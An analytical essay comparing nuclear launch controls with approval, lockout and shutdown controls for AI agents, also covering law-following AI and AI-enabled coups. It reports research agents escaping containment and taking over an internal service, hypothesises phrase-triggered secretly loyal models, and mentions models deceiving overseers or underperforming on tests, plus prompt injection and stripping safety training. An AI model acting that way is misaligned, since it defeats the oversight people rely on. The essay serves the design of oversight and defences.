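OpenAI's first repairs, in early July, included removing the shared credential from new research jobs. The agents got out again within three days, so fixing the known flaws was not enough. Its August plan adds tighter limits on network access across its research systems, regular automated attacks on its own defences, and monitoring of the reasoning that models write down as they work. OpenAI is also centralizing incident response, which should make it harder for a few people on call to dismiss an alarm like the one in June.

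CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that the company considers the break-in a failure of alignment as much as of security. Alignment here means training a model to be less likely to take harmful or unauthorized actions. Nuclear forces similarly screen and train their crews, though OpenAI can also retrain the model itself. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. That may be the only way to keep up with thousands of fast agents, but a monitoring model may share blind spots with the agent it watches, especially if one company trained both.

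Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack the classifier with synthetic examples, and improvements to the classifier cut the share of attacks it missed from 12% to 7%. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps for individual and team subscribers. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

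METR wants outsiders to investigate such incidents more thoroughly. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators should establish whether agents deceived people, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. That could take weeks or months. METR's team had six days on site at OpenAI. The company had limited the inquiry to one week in July, which excluded the warnings from May and June.

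## Checking whether an order to an AI is legitimate

An AI system may receive an authentic order from someone who has no right to give it. The official or executive is who he claims to be, his credentials are valid, and he wants exactly what he has asked for, but the order is illegal. The break-in at Hugging Face was a different problem, because nobody at OpenAI had asked the agents to attack anyone. Better authentication cannot help against an order that is authentic but illegal. Nuclear forces rely on officers' duty to refuse such orders, which is a weak safeguard. If AI systems replace the officers, that safeguard disappears unless somebody builds a substitute.

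### Why seizing power has taken many people

AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) begins with how people stage coups without AI. They need soldiers to occupy the broadcasting station, officials to carry out the new decrees, and engineers to keep the telephones working. Any of these people can refuse, warn somebody or work slowly. In the Soviet coup of August 1991, for example, several commanders reportedly agreed to block nuclear orders from the plotters.

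Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that sufficiently capable and obedient AI would remove a coup's need for human help. Suppose a coup needs 100 officers, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them obey is 0.9<sup>100</sup>, or about 1 in 38,000. If 100 copies of one AI model do the same work, and the model has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them obey is 90%, because the copies all decide alike. Real officers don't decide independently, since many wait to see which side is winning, but they are much less alike than copies of one model.

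The paper describes several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey him personally. The head of an AI company could make a model secretly loyal to him, and it would pass every test and then serve him once an army had installed it. Or a small group could keep the best systems to itself and use them to hack, persuade, plan and design weapons faster than anyone could respond.

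Nobody has staged such a coup, so this is a forecast about systems more capable than today's. Much would depend on physical force, since software cannot occupy a street. As long as armies consist mostly of people, a would-be dictator has to win some of them over, though he would need fewer if AI already ran communications, payroll and surveillance.

A commenter on the paper's LessWrong page argues that anyone who attempts a coup with AI makes it very easy for a misaligned system to seize power for itself, because the plotter has to trust the AI and can't easily use people to control it at the same time. The commenter adds that if the AI did hand the plotter power, that would be at least some evidence that alignment was working.

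### Rules, approvers and audits

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies and governments to publish rules on what their systems may be used for, and to apply those rules to their own leaders. A published rule against, say, using military AI on domestic opponents gives an employee or a legislator a specific standard to cite.

The most dangerous tasks should require approval from several people, as companies already require for access to model weights. Retraining a model needs at least as much protection, since anyone who can retrain it can remove its rules. But several approvers can check a leader only if the leader can't choose or dismiss them all. The Betts–Waxman plan for certifying a nuclear first strike had this weakness, because the president could choose and dismiss the officials who would certify the order.

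Finding a secret loyalty is harder, because a disloyal developer could train a model to behave normally until it receives a particular phrase. A five-word phrase from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10<sup>20</sup> possibilities, too many for auditors to try. They therefore need to see how the company trained the model, including the data it used and who changed what, as well as how the finished model behaves. They also have to establish that the version they examined is the one in use, which a digital fingerprint of the weights can show if somebody independent checks it on the machines that run the model.

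The paper also recommends sharing advanced AI with several institutions, so that a legislature or court has AI that can match the systems it supervises. It recommends buying AI for critical government work from several independent suppliers, so that a single secret loyalty would not reach every system. The drawback is that more organizations would hold dangerous capabilities, and somebody could steal or misuse them at any of those organizations.

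### Law-following AI

All these measures control the people around the AI. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose putting a check in the AI itself. An AI agent in a high-stakes setting such as government would be loyal to the people it works for but would refuse to take illegal actions for them. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman" and fear that a government staffed largely by henchmen would be much more prone to tyranny than one staffed by people.

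The law in question is broad and includes core parts of constitutional and criminal law. O'Keefe and colleagues want legislators to impose legal duties directly on AI agents, which would be a large change because legal duties now fall on human beings. They have in mind agents that can do anything at a computer as well as a human expert, though they think a less demanding definition would probably suit actual legislation.

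Earlier scholars who wanted machines to obey the law mostly imagined programmers translating a few rules into code. This works well for a speed limit but badly for a word like "reasonable". O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current AI models can read and reason about ordinary legal texts with some reliability. A future agent could search for the relevant statute, notice when a court has changed its meaning, and consult a lawyer in a hard case.

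The usual alternative is to let the agent act and hold its owner liable afterwards. O'Keefe and colleagues don't object to this, but they consider it a weak safeguard in government, where immunity doctrines often protect officials and the state. It is even weaker against a coup, because the coup's leaders, if they won, would control the courts that might otherwise punish them. This is why O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want governments to verify that agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before giving them any power.

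Verifying that an AI agent will follow the law may be the hardest part. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) finds existing legal analogues for an entity that has duties without being a full legal person, so the law could probably adapt. Hernandez Delgado is more doubtful that the idea is technically feasible, because capable models have deceived their overseers in recent experiments. An agent might therefore comply with the law during evaluation and stop once supervision weakened. Military screening can also miss a disloyal officer, but the same flaw in a model would appear in every copy.

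The field is young. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarizes three days of discussion among more than forty scholars, mostly from law and computer science, and is not meant to report a consensus.

### When the AI is wrong

An AI that judges legality will sometimes refuse a lawful order. Unlawful orders are presumably rare, so even a low error rate can produce many more wrong refusals than right ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency's AI systems receive a million orders, 100 of them unlawful. If the systems wrongly refuse 0.1% of the lawful orders, they will make about 1,000 wrong refusals and at most 100 right ones.

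| How readily the AI refuses | Unlawful orders refused | Lawful orders refused | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever it has a doubt | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| When an order looks probably unlawful | 85 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| Only when an order is clearly unlawful | 60 | about 10 | 86% |

If an AI refused every order it doubted, the agency using it would soon switch the checks off, as many Claude Code users did with permission requests. This is a good reason to limit refusal to clear cases. But with that limit, 40 unlawful orders go through, and a clever official will try to make sure his order is among them.

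An official could get an AI to follow an illegal order by lying about the facts. Arresting an opposition leader is a crime in most circumstances but may be lawful with a warrant, so he tells the AI there is a warrant. If the AI has access to the court's records, it can look for one, but the official may control that access. He can also split the job among copies of the AI, so that one compiles a list of addresses, another books vehicles, and a third drafts a notice of closure for a newspaper. Each task looks routine without its purpose, much as a nuclear launch crew sees a plan number but not the reasons for the launch. Logs that cover all the copies would help, provided someone outside the official's control reads them.

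The more serious objection is that the AI could obstruct a lawful government. Lawyers disagree about whether many official acts are legal until a court decides, and some emergencies end before then. If an AI refused every disputed order, whoever trained it would in effect hold a veto over elected leaders. Truman kept control of the bomb from generals so that unelected people would not make such choices, and the people who run AI companies are also unelected.

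O'Keefe and colleagues reply that law is at least a more legitimate standard than the values a company might choose for its AI, since legislatures and courts make law in public and can change it. This is persuasive for settled law, but much less so when two people both claim to be president, as in Moscow in 1991, because the AI then has to decide whose courts and decrees count. A leader with a compliant legislature can also make a terrible order lawful, and a law-following AI would then carry it out.

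An AI that never judges whether an order is legitimate also has a political effect, though a less visible one. It obeys anyone with a valid credential, whether that person won an election, stole a password or has just cancelled the next election. Its obedience is neutral only if the people who control the credentials are always entitled to them.

### Asking, delaying and referring

Between obeying and refusing, an AI can do what Robert Kehler said he would have done with a puzzling nuclear order, and ask for more information. A careful version might work like this:

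1. The AI asks which law permits the action and who approved it, and records the answers.
2. If the answers don't settle the matter, it holds back any step that nobody could undo, and continues with the rest of its work.
3. It refers the order to a second institution, such as a court or an inspector general, through a channel that both sides agreed in advance.
4. It authenticates the reply and follows it.

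The AI now only has to recognize when an order's legality is in doubt, so it can use a lower threshold. In the example above, the setting that flags the most orders would refer about 10,100 of them to the second institution. If that institution judged them all correctly, it would catch 95 of the 100 unlawful orders and permanently block no lawful ones. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 1,700 hours, roughly one lawyer's working year, and would delay about 1% of the agency's orders.

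Reviewers get tired, though, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, and fewer than one in a hundred of these referrals would be unlawful. A sensible design would refuse the most clearly unlawful orders outright and send reviewers the rest in order of potential harm, so that they see the most serious ones while still fresh.

Someone must also decide what happens if no reply comes. If silence counts as consent, as it did with the Minuteman one-vote timer, a plotter will cut the second institution's telephone line, as the Soviet plotters cut Gorbachev's. If silence counts as refusal, an enemy can paralyse the government by destroying the institution, and an AI running air defences might wait for a judge while missiles land. No default suits every task, because payments and arrests can usually wait a day but a defence against incoming missiles can't.

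Referral through an agreed channel is very different from an AI contacting outsiders whenever it suspects wrongdoing. Anyone who could make an innocent project look criminal could get such an AI to leak secrets to a newspaper. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. It gives the same reason as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, that such attempts have needed many people's cooperation. But it prefers Claude to raise concerns or decline rather than take drastic action alone, because Claude often lacks context, can't verify what people tell it, and may be the target of a deception.

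Such a preference is enough for asking and refusing, but referral also needs an institution that is willing to receive the question, has the security clearance to read it, and can answer quickly. No such institution has ever existed for questions about the legality of a nuclear launch.

### Where AI already meets nuclear release

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a political statement, not a treaty, and included no definitions or means of verification. A month later Congress put a related policy into the US defence act for fiscal 2025. The terms of the two differ, although Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) treats them as the same policy.

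The American provision is section 1638, whose text AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces. It makes it US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" in any of three ways:

- through the functionality of weapons systems
- through "the validation of communications from command authorities"
- through the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons

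The Lima statement covers the president's decision, and this last item covers what happens afterwards. In practice, this last item supports keeping people in the war room and the launch centres. The item on validation covers authentication, so an AI that made Emergency Action Messages easier to forge would go against US policy.

Section 1638 is weaker than some descriptions of it. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* describes it as directing that nuclear weapons remain under "meaningful human control", a phrase that does not appear in the provision. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, from Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, presents it as ensuring that final authorization stays with humans. But the provision uses "should" and includes no penalty or reporting duty. Nobody has defined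 "positive human action" either, so the term might cover an officer who presses a button because of an on-screen instruction.

The same section also supports the use of AI in early-warning networks, strategic communications and planning. A president could therefore make a fully human decision based on an alarm raised by an AI and a plan drafted by an AI. The section doesn't address whether the president's order is lawful. It helps with that only indirectly, because requiring human action keeps people in the process who could refuse the order.

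Congress has added little since. The House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon to report by 31 December 2025 on its plans for AI in nuclear command and control, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2026 HASC NDAA Fact Sheet* (2025). The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* reviews the nuclear provisions of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act and mentions none on AI. The Institute for Law & AI lists the five AI provisions in the act that it considers most important for governance. One concerns waivers for autonomous weapons, but none concerns nuclear release.

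A bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June 2026 would go further. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) lists AI used to select targets for a nuclear weapon, or to launch or detonate one, as the first of its "high-consequence" applications. The Pentagon could not put such a system into operation until an official at least as senior as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs had approved it in writing. Before that, the department would have to complete realistic tests and a legal review, and set out how trained operators could override the system or shut it down. Congress would get 15 days' notice or, in extraordinary circumstances, notice within 48 hours afterwards.

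This has a stricter procedure than section 1638, but it would regulate AI in a nuclear launch where one might have expected a ban. It also approves a type of system once, before use, which is closer to certifying a launch crew than to checking an order. A system that had passed every test would still be unable to tell a lawful order from an unlawful one unless its designers had given it a way to do so.

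The bill went to the Armed Services Committee. The committee's own defence bill for fiscal 2027 called for a department-wide "ecosystem" for AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. The House version, described in MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. If agents spread through the Pentagon, most of the doubtful orders they receive will not involve nuclear weapons, so section 1638 will not apply to those orders.

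### Who decides what is lawful

A dispute in February 2026 showed how much depends on who interprets the rules. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When it refused to drop these exceptions, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, the Pentagon moved to label it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

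Under an "all lawful purposes" contract, the government decides what is lawful and the AI does as it is told, whereas a law-following AI would form its own view and might refuse. The Pentagon argued that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use what they buy. Anthropic was concerned that the law did not yet account for what AI makes possible, so a lawful use could still be dangerous. Both arguments have merit, and neither side proposed an independent body to settle doubtful cases as they arose.

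The White House accord of September 2026 also gives an AI no independent body to which it could refer a doubtful order from the president. Trump signed the accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. An auditor with enough access might find that an AI is secretly loyal to a chief executive. But the accord is voluntary, and Trump said that he would choose the person to oversee it, who would therefore not be independent of him.

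## What carries over from nuclear weapons to AI

The nuclear systems differ most in what happens when the leaders are dead or out of contact. In the last column of the table, "silence" means the weapons stay unused in that case, and "firing" means the remaining people or equipment can still launch them.

| System | Who can start a launch | Who can stop it | What is checked | If leaders are cut off |
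|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's shared bombs | The US president, with an allied crew to fly the mission | The United States, by withholding the order or code; the host, by keeping its aircraft on the ground | The order and the weapon's unlock code | Silence |
| US missiles today | The president alone | Officers who take the president's call, by refusing; launch crews, in theory | The president's identity, then the message's codes | Silence, unless a surviving command post sends an order |
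| Eisenhower's advance orders | Certain commanders, after a major attack | The president, if he could reach them | The commander's own judgement of the attack | Firing |
| Soviet and Russian main system | Probably the leader and two senior officials; perhaps the General Staff alone | Anyone whose part is essential, by refusing | Codes and, in one account, a "missile attack" signal | Silence |
| Perimeter | Officers in a bunker, with advance permission | Leaders, by withholding permission; the officers | Permission, lost contact and nuclear explosions | Firing, once switched on |
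| British Trident | The prime minister, or the captain if the government is gone | Officers on board, by refusing | Two sets of codes, or signs that the government is gone | Either, depending on the letter |
| Stored warheads in China and India | The top leadership, with the warheads' custodians | The custodians, by keeping the warheads | A formal order to release and assemble | Silence |

Several entries are best guesses. Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues warn that secrecy limits outsiders to modest claims about nuclear command systems. For China, AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* says that the chairman of the Central Military Commission alone holds launch authority, while descriptions of the country's alert stages refer to the whole commission.

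Some nuclear systems can't fire when nobody can be reached to authorize a launch, because the people at the launcher lack either a code or the warhead itself. In others, a crew, a commander or a bunker already has everything needed to fire. Designers of AI controls face the same choice of whether an agent can act when nobody answers its request for approval. None of the checks in the table establishes whether an order is lawful, so AI developers can't copy a legal check from any of these systems.

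### Why critics reject the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It sorts them into four areas: the early development of the technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Authorizing individual actions is not one of the four. Most critics of the analogy have also criticized other proposals, especially an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

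AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* makes three objections to the nuclear model: AI has uses across the whole economy, it needs no ingredient as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium, and its strategic value grows gradually, whereas even one crude bomb transforms a country's position. A 2024 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* adds that AI development is spread across tens of firms and many countries, and recommends studying controls on cyberspace, outer space and biological weapons instead.

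These are good reasons to doubt that a few governments could keep AI to themselves. They matter less for release controls, which apply to a system someone already has. A telephone company can require two signatures before an AI shuts down its network, no matter how many firms sell AI.

AI's generality makes it harder to decide which actions need a signature. A missile launch is one recognizable act, but somebody can do harm with AI through a series of ordinary steps. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, compares the danger to nuclear winter rather than nuclear war and warns against all-or-nothing thinking. Requiring authorization for one dramatic action would do little about harm that accumulates slowly. Derek Thompson, a journalist, suggested in a 2026 interview that the nuclear analogy holds only for the parts of AI that are like nuclear weapons. The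 same limit makes sense for release controls because it confines them to a short list of drastic actions.

Elaborate checks are also more practical for rare actions. A launch officer can serve a whole career without receiving a real order, so an elaborate check adds little to daily work. But if an AI agent takes 500 actions in a day and each takes someone two minutes to approve, the approvals take almost 17 hours.

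Copying has no close nuclear equivalent either. Sastry and colleagues point out that knowing how a nuclear weapon works has often not been enough to build one, but anyone with a copy of a model's weights and moderate expertise can avoid the huge cost of training it. In one experiment they cite, researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and a single chip. Unlike a warhead, an AI agent may also look for a way around its controls, as OpenAI's agents did before the break-in at Hugging Face.

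Some people use the nuclear analogy to argue about who should control AI, which is a separate matter. In *The most important question nobody’s asking about AI*, Patel (2026) responds to the argument that no government would let a private company own nuclear weapons. He says that AI is more like industrialization than a single weapon, and that neither the companies nor the Pentagon is qualified to look after superintelligence. Even if he is right, somebody still has to approve dangerous actions, so it becomes more important to divide that power.

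Hatz defends the analogy by arguing that even a mismatch can teach us something, namely that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. That defence is fair as long as people compare the controls one at a time.

### Coded locks and lockouts

The coded lock carries over to AI in part, depending on what it is attached to. It works on a nuclear weapon because every detonation has to pass through it. A general-purpose AI model has no single path to harm that a lock could block, but a dangerous tool often does. For example, if the software that shuts down telephone exchanges requires a code, the lock can stop an AI agent as well as a thief. The nuclear lock carries over almost completely to tools like this.

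A lock on a chip has to distinguish dangerous work from harmless work. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could require regular tests of a model during training and stop the training if the model's abilities passed a set limit. This would be much more selective than stopping all work on the chip, but a poor test could miss a dangerous ability, and a model might perform badly on purpose.

Rivals would also find it difficult to share such a lock. Hatz cites Ding's 2024 study of American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety. It found that sharing more complex safety technology takes close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks revealing sensitive information. Chip locks are at least as complex as nuclear ones. A coded lock does not carry over at all to a usable stolen copy of a model's weights.

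The limited-try lockout carries over in part. AI needs it even more than nuclear weapons do, because software can guess quickly. At 1,000 guesses a second, an agent could try every six-digit code in under 17 minutes. But the limit has to cover all agents together, because they can share their results. If 1,200 agents each get five tries and share what they find, they can make 6,000 different guesses and have a 0.6% chance of finding the code, compared with 0.0005% for one agent.

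After a lockout, a nuclear weapon may have to go back to the factory. A lockout that severe would be a poor response to an AI agent's honest mistake, and it would let one faulty agent disable a tool that everyone needs. For AI, it makes more sense to suspend the agent's access, leave the tool available to authorized people, and have someone investigate.

### Command disable

Command disable carries over well to an AI that runs only on its owner's computers. The owner can cancel its credentials, cut its network connection and stop the program. Disabling a warhead ruins its components, but the owner can restart the AI if the alarm was false, so people should be more willing to disable an AI.

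The ability to disable a stolen warhead does not carry over to copies of an AI model that have left the owner's computers, because stopping one copy leaves the others running. Even on the owner's computers, the off switch must be somewhere the AI can't reach, which was not true of the internal service that OpenAI's agents took over.

Delegation Risk Framework's *Nuclear Launch Authority*, an unsigned online comparison of nuclear command systems, applies the always/never dilemma to shutting down AI. The two possible errors are stopping a beneficial system and failing to stop a dangerous one, and which is worse depends on what the AI can do. It suggests that vague shutdown criteria may be safer than published thresholds, because people can work around thresholds they know. Britain benefits from similar uncertainty about what its letters of last resort say. But people outside the company can't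 enforce a shutdown rule they can't read, so it would be better to publish the rule and keep only some of the tests secret.

### Sealed codes and fixed messages

Sealed authenticators can be adapted to AI almost unchanged. Instead of using a paper card, an approver can sign a permission that is valid for one action and expires soon afterwards. Computers can check long signatures instantly, whereas Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control* reports that passwords of more than twelve digits proved unusable under battlefield conditions.

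AI systems need a replacement for the physical seal, though. A crew can see that a sealed card has been opened, but someone can copy a digital key without leaving a trace. The signing key should therefore stay in separate hardware that signs requests without revealing it. Otherwise, an agent that can read the key can approve its own actions, like a launch officer who has read the sealed card.

The fixed message format carries over in part. It suits a short list of drastic actions, where an order might specify only one telephone exchange, one action and a time limit, which leaves no room for the hidden instructions used in prompt injection. The format would be useless for most of an agent's work, because people value agents partly for understanding loosely worded requests.

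*An Example in Which System Integrity is Critical*, a chapter on system safety, describes a requirement that a valid nuclear launch message "results inevitably in a launch". This requirement should not carry over to AI along with the message format. A valid message should allow an AI agent to act without compelling it to, so that the agent or another approver can still object. The people who approve an action should also see the reasons for it.

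### The two-person rule

The two-person rule applies unchanged to rare AI actions that people have time to consider. Anderson gives a nuclear example from the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine to force it to the surface. Its captain thought war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, but this required the agreement of three senior officers, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. All three had heard the same explosions, but Arkhipov judged the evidence differently, and this prevented the launch.

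Copies of one AI model tend to make the same decisions, so requiring both an agent and its copy to approve an action provides little of the protection of a two-person rule. Using different models helps to some extent, as does giving the second approver a different job, such as looking for reasons to refuse.

The mathematics of shared approval also applies to AI unchanged. In 1979, Blakley and Shamir independently invented secret sharing, which can give different groups different amounts of power. In Anderson's example, two cabinet ministers, three generals, or one minister and two generals can recover an unlock code. The code is a point on a vertical axis. Each minister receives a point on a line that crosses the axis at the code, so any two ministers' points determine the line and the code. Each general receives a point on a plane that contains the line and crosses the axis at the same place.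 Three points on the plane that don't all lie on one line determine the plane, and therefore the code. An AI company could use the same method to require approval from, say, two directors, or one director and two outside auditors.

Anderson also warns that a commander's death should not leave his deputy with both halves of a key. The same problem can easily arise with AI agents if two managers let one assistant handle their approvals, because that assistant then holds both votes.

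### Separate custody

Separate custody carries over in part. Model weights are poorly suited to it because a model needs all of them to run, and a thief needs only one complete copy. But a company can keep a model apart from the credentials for its most dangerous tools. For example, a ministry might run the AI while the telephone company holds the only credential that can shut down the telephone network. The ministry would then need the telephone company's cooperation, just as a general needs another agency's cooperation when that agency stores the warheads.

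Moving a warhead takes hours, which gives other people time to notice. A credential can cross the country in a fraction of a second, so keeping it in a separate place does not by itself provide that time. Designers would have to add a waiting period and make sure somebody is watching during it.

### Advance orders

Almost everything an AI agent does depends on permission that somebody gave earlier. This permission has the same main weakness as advance orders for nuclear forces, because the person who writes it cannot foresee every situation. Feaver and Geers write that narrow conditions in a nuclear order may not fit the emergency, while broad ones give the commander too much discretion. They also note that advance permission costs almost nothing compared with communications that could survive any attack. The low cost is a large part of its appeal, and companies may also be tempted to rely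 on advance permission when human reviewers are expensive.

It would have been hard to take authority back from a commander in the middle of a nuclear crisis, even after communications returned. An AI agent's authority can be easier to end, because it can expire after ten minutes as long as a system outside the agent's control enforces the limit.

Feaver and Geers think the case for advance permission is much stronger for defensive weapons, because there is little time to use them and a mistake may do less harm. The same applies to AI. It makes sense to let an agent block harmful software without asking. But an agent that strikes back at the apparent attacker may hit the wrong country, because attackers often route their traffic through other people's computers.

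### Comparing the two kinds of error

How strict a control should be depends on the cost of each error and how often there is a chance to make it:

Expected loss = (unauthorized attempts × chance that one passes × its cost) + (needed actions × chance of wrongful blocking × its cost)

Almost no nuclear launches are needed, but wrongly allowing or wrongly blocking one could be catastrophic. Mistakes about most AI actions do only modest harm, but a huge number of these actions are needed, so the harm from wrongful blocking soon adds up even if each action has only a small chance of being blocked.

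Suppose a government has an AI that can disable a national telecom network to stop malicious software from spreading. A rebel official, a hacker or a confused agent might also try to disable it. The government wants people to approve each shutdown, and can use one approver or some combination of three. Each has a 1% chance of approving an unauthorized attempt and a 10% chance of failing to approve a needed one, independently of the others. There are five unauthorized attempts a year, each costing $2 billion if it succeeds, and two needed shutdowns, each costing $50 million if blocked. All of these figures are illustrative. The k-of-n formulas used for missile crews then give:

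| Approval rule | Unauthorized attempt passes | Needed shutdown blocked | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 1% | 10% | $110 million |
| Any one of three | 3% | 0.1% | $297 million |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 2.8% | $5.8 million |
| All three | 0.0001% | 27% | $27 million |

Requiring two of three approvals is better than relying on a single approver on both counts, so a single approver is never the best choice with these error rates. Requiring all three almost eliminates unauthorized shutdowns, but it blocks so many needed ones that the total loss is nearly five times as high.

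The best rule depends on the ratio between the number of unauthorized attempts times their cost ($10 billion here) and the number of needed shutdowns times their cost ($100 million here). That ratio is 100. Two of three is best when the ratio is between about 0.9 and about 820. Above that range, all three is better, and below it, any one of three is better.

The 1% figure assumes that approvers are paying attention. Two-of-three approval reduces errors only when approvers are wrong less than half the time. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved about 86% of the dangerous commands. If these three approvers were that careless, two-of-three approval would let 95% of unauthorized attempts through, compared with 86% for a single approver.

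### When delay is costly

During a wave of cyberattacks, the government might need 50 shutdowns a year and lose $400 million each time one is blocked, because the malicious software keeps spreading. With everything else unchanged, the expected losses become:

- $317 million if any one of three can approve
- $563 million with two of three
- $2.1 billion with one approver
- $5.4 billion if all three must approve

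Letting any one of three approvers authorize a shutdown is now the best rule, though it was the worst before. A short deadline strengthens the case for it, because approvers are harder to reach. If each approver has only a 50% chance of answering in time, requiring two of the three approvals would block half of the needed shutdowns, while requiring only one would block 12.5%.

The government could let the AI isolate one small district for 15 minutes without asking, and keep two-of-three approval for a national shutdown. This would be more precise than loosening the approval rule for the whole network. A mistaken isolation would be brief and cost far less than $2 billion. Feaver and Geers point out that defenders can usually stop a cyberattack without knowing who is behind it, so this kind of action needs little investigation first. They also suggest that some attacks are too fast for a human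 commander to stop even with advance permission, and that an automatic response is the closer equivalent to advance permission in the nuclear case.

Not all cyber defence is that urgent. In 2011, when American authorities moved against Coreflood, a network of infected computers, they had to notify users and get their permission before removing the malicious software from their machines. Feaver and Geers also note that attackers often go through many steps at human speed, which gives defenders several chances to stop them. The looser rule should therefore cover only actions that cannot wait.

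### When approvers share one source

The calculations so far assume that the three approvers make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that they all rely on the same screen, and that in 1% of unauthorized attempts it shows a false picture that convinces all three to approve. In the original example, the chance that an unauthorized attempt passes under two-of-three approval rises from 0.03% to just over 1%, and the expected loss rises from $5.8 million to $106 million. Requiring all three to approve would not help, because they would all see the same false picture, and it would raise the loss to $127 million by blocking more needed shutdowns.

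Here, adding an independent check that an attacker would have to defeat separately reduces the expected loss more than adding another approver. Suppose the government keeps two-of-three approval but also requires an engineer to confirm the situation using separate equipment, with the same 1% and 10% error rates. This system would let through about 0.01% of unauthorized attempts and block 12.5% of needed shutdowns, for an expected loss of $14 million.

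The same mistake about independence affects the Delegation Risk Framework's estimates for nuclear weapons. The framework calculates an expected loss of $600 million a year for the American system and $275 million for the Soviet one, using probabilities that are mostly guesses. In its American scenario, the president believes a false alarm and orders a launch, and the calculation gives the coded locks a 99% chance of stopping it. But the president's order would carry the unlock codes, so the locks would not stop the launch. Without that factor, the American figure rises to about $11 billion. The Soviet estimate uses the same calculation for its normal chain of command, and rises to about $10 billion when the factor is removed.

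The British estimate contains a simpler error. The framework's own figures imply an expected loss of $2.1 billion a year from an unauthorized British launch, but its summary lists $210 million. Correcting that alone raises the British total from $515 million to $2.4 billion and makes Britain's system look the worst of the three, although it looks the best once the American and Soviet figures are corrected too.
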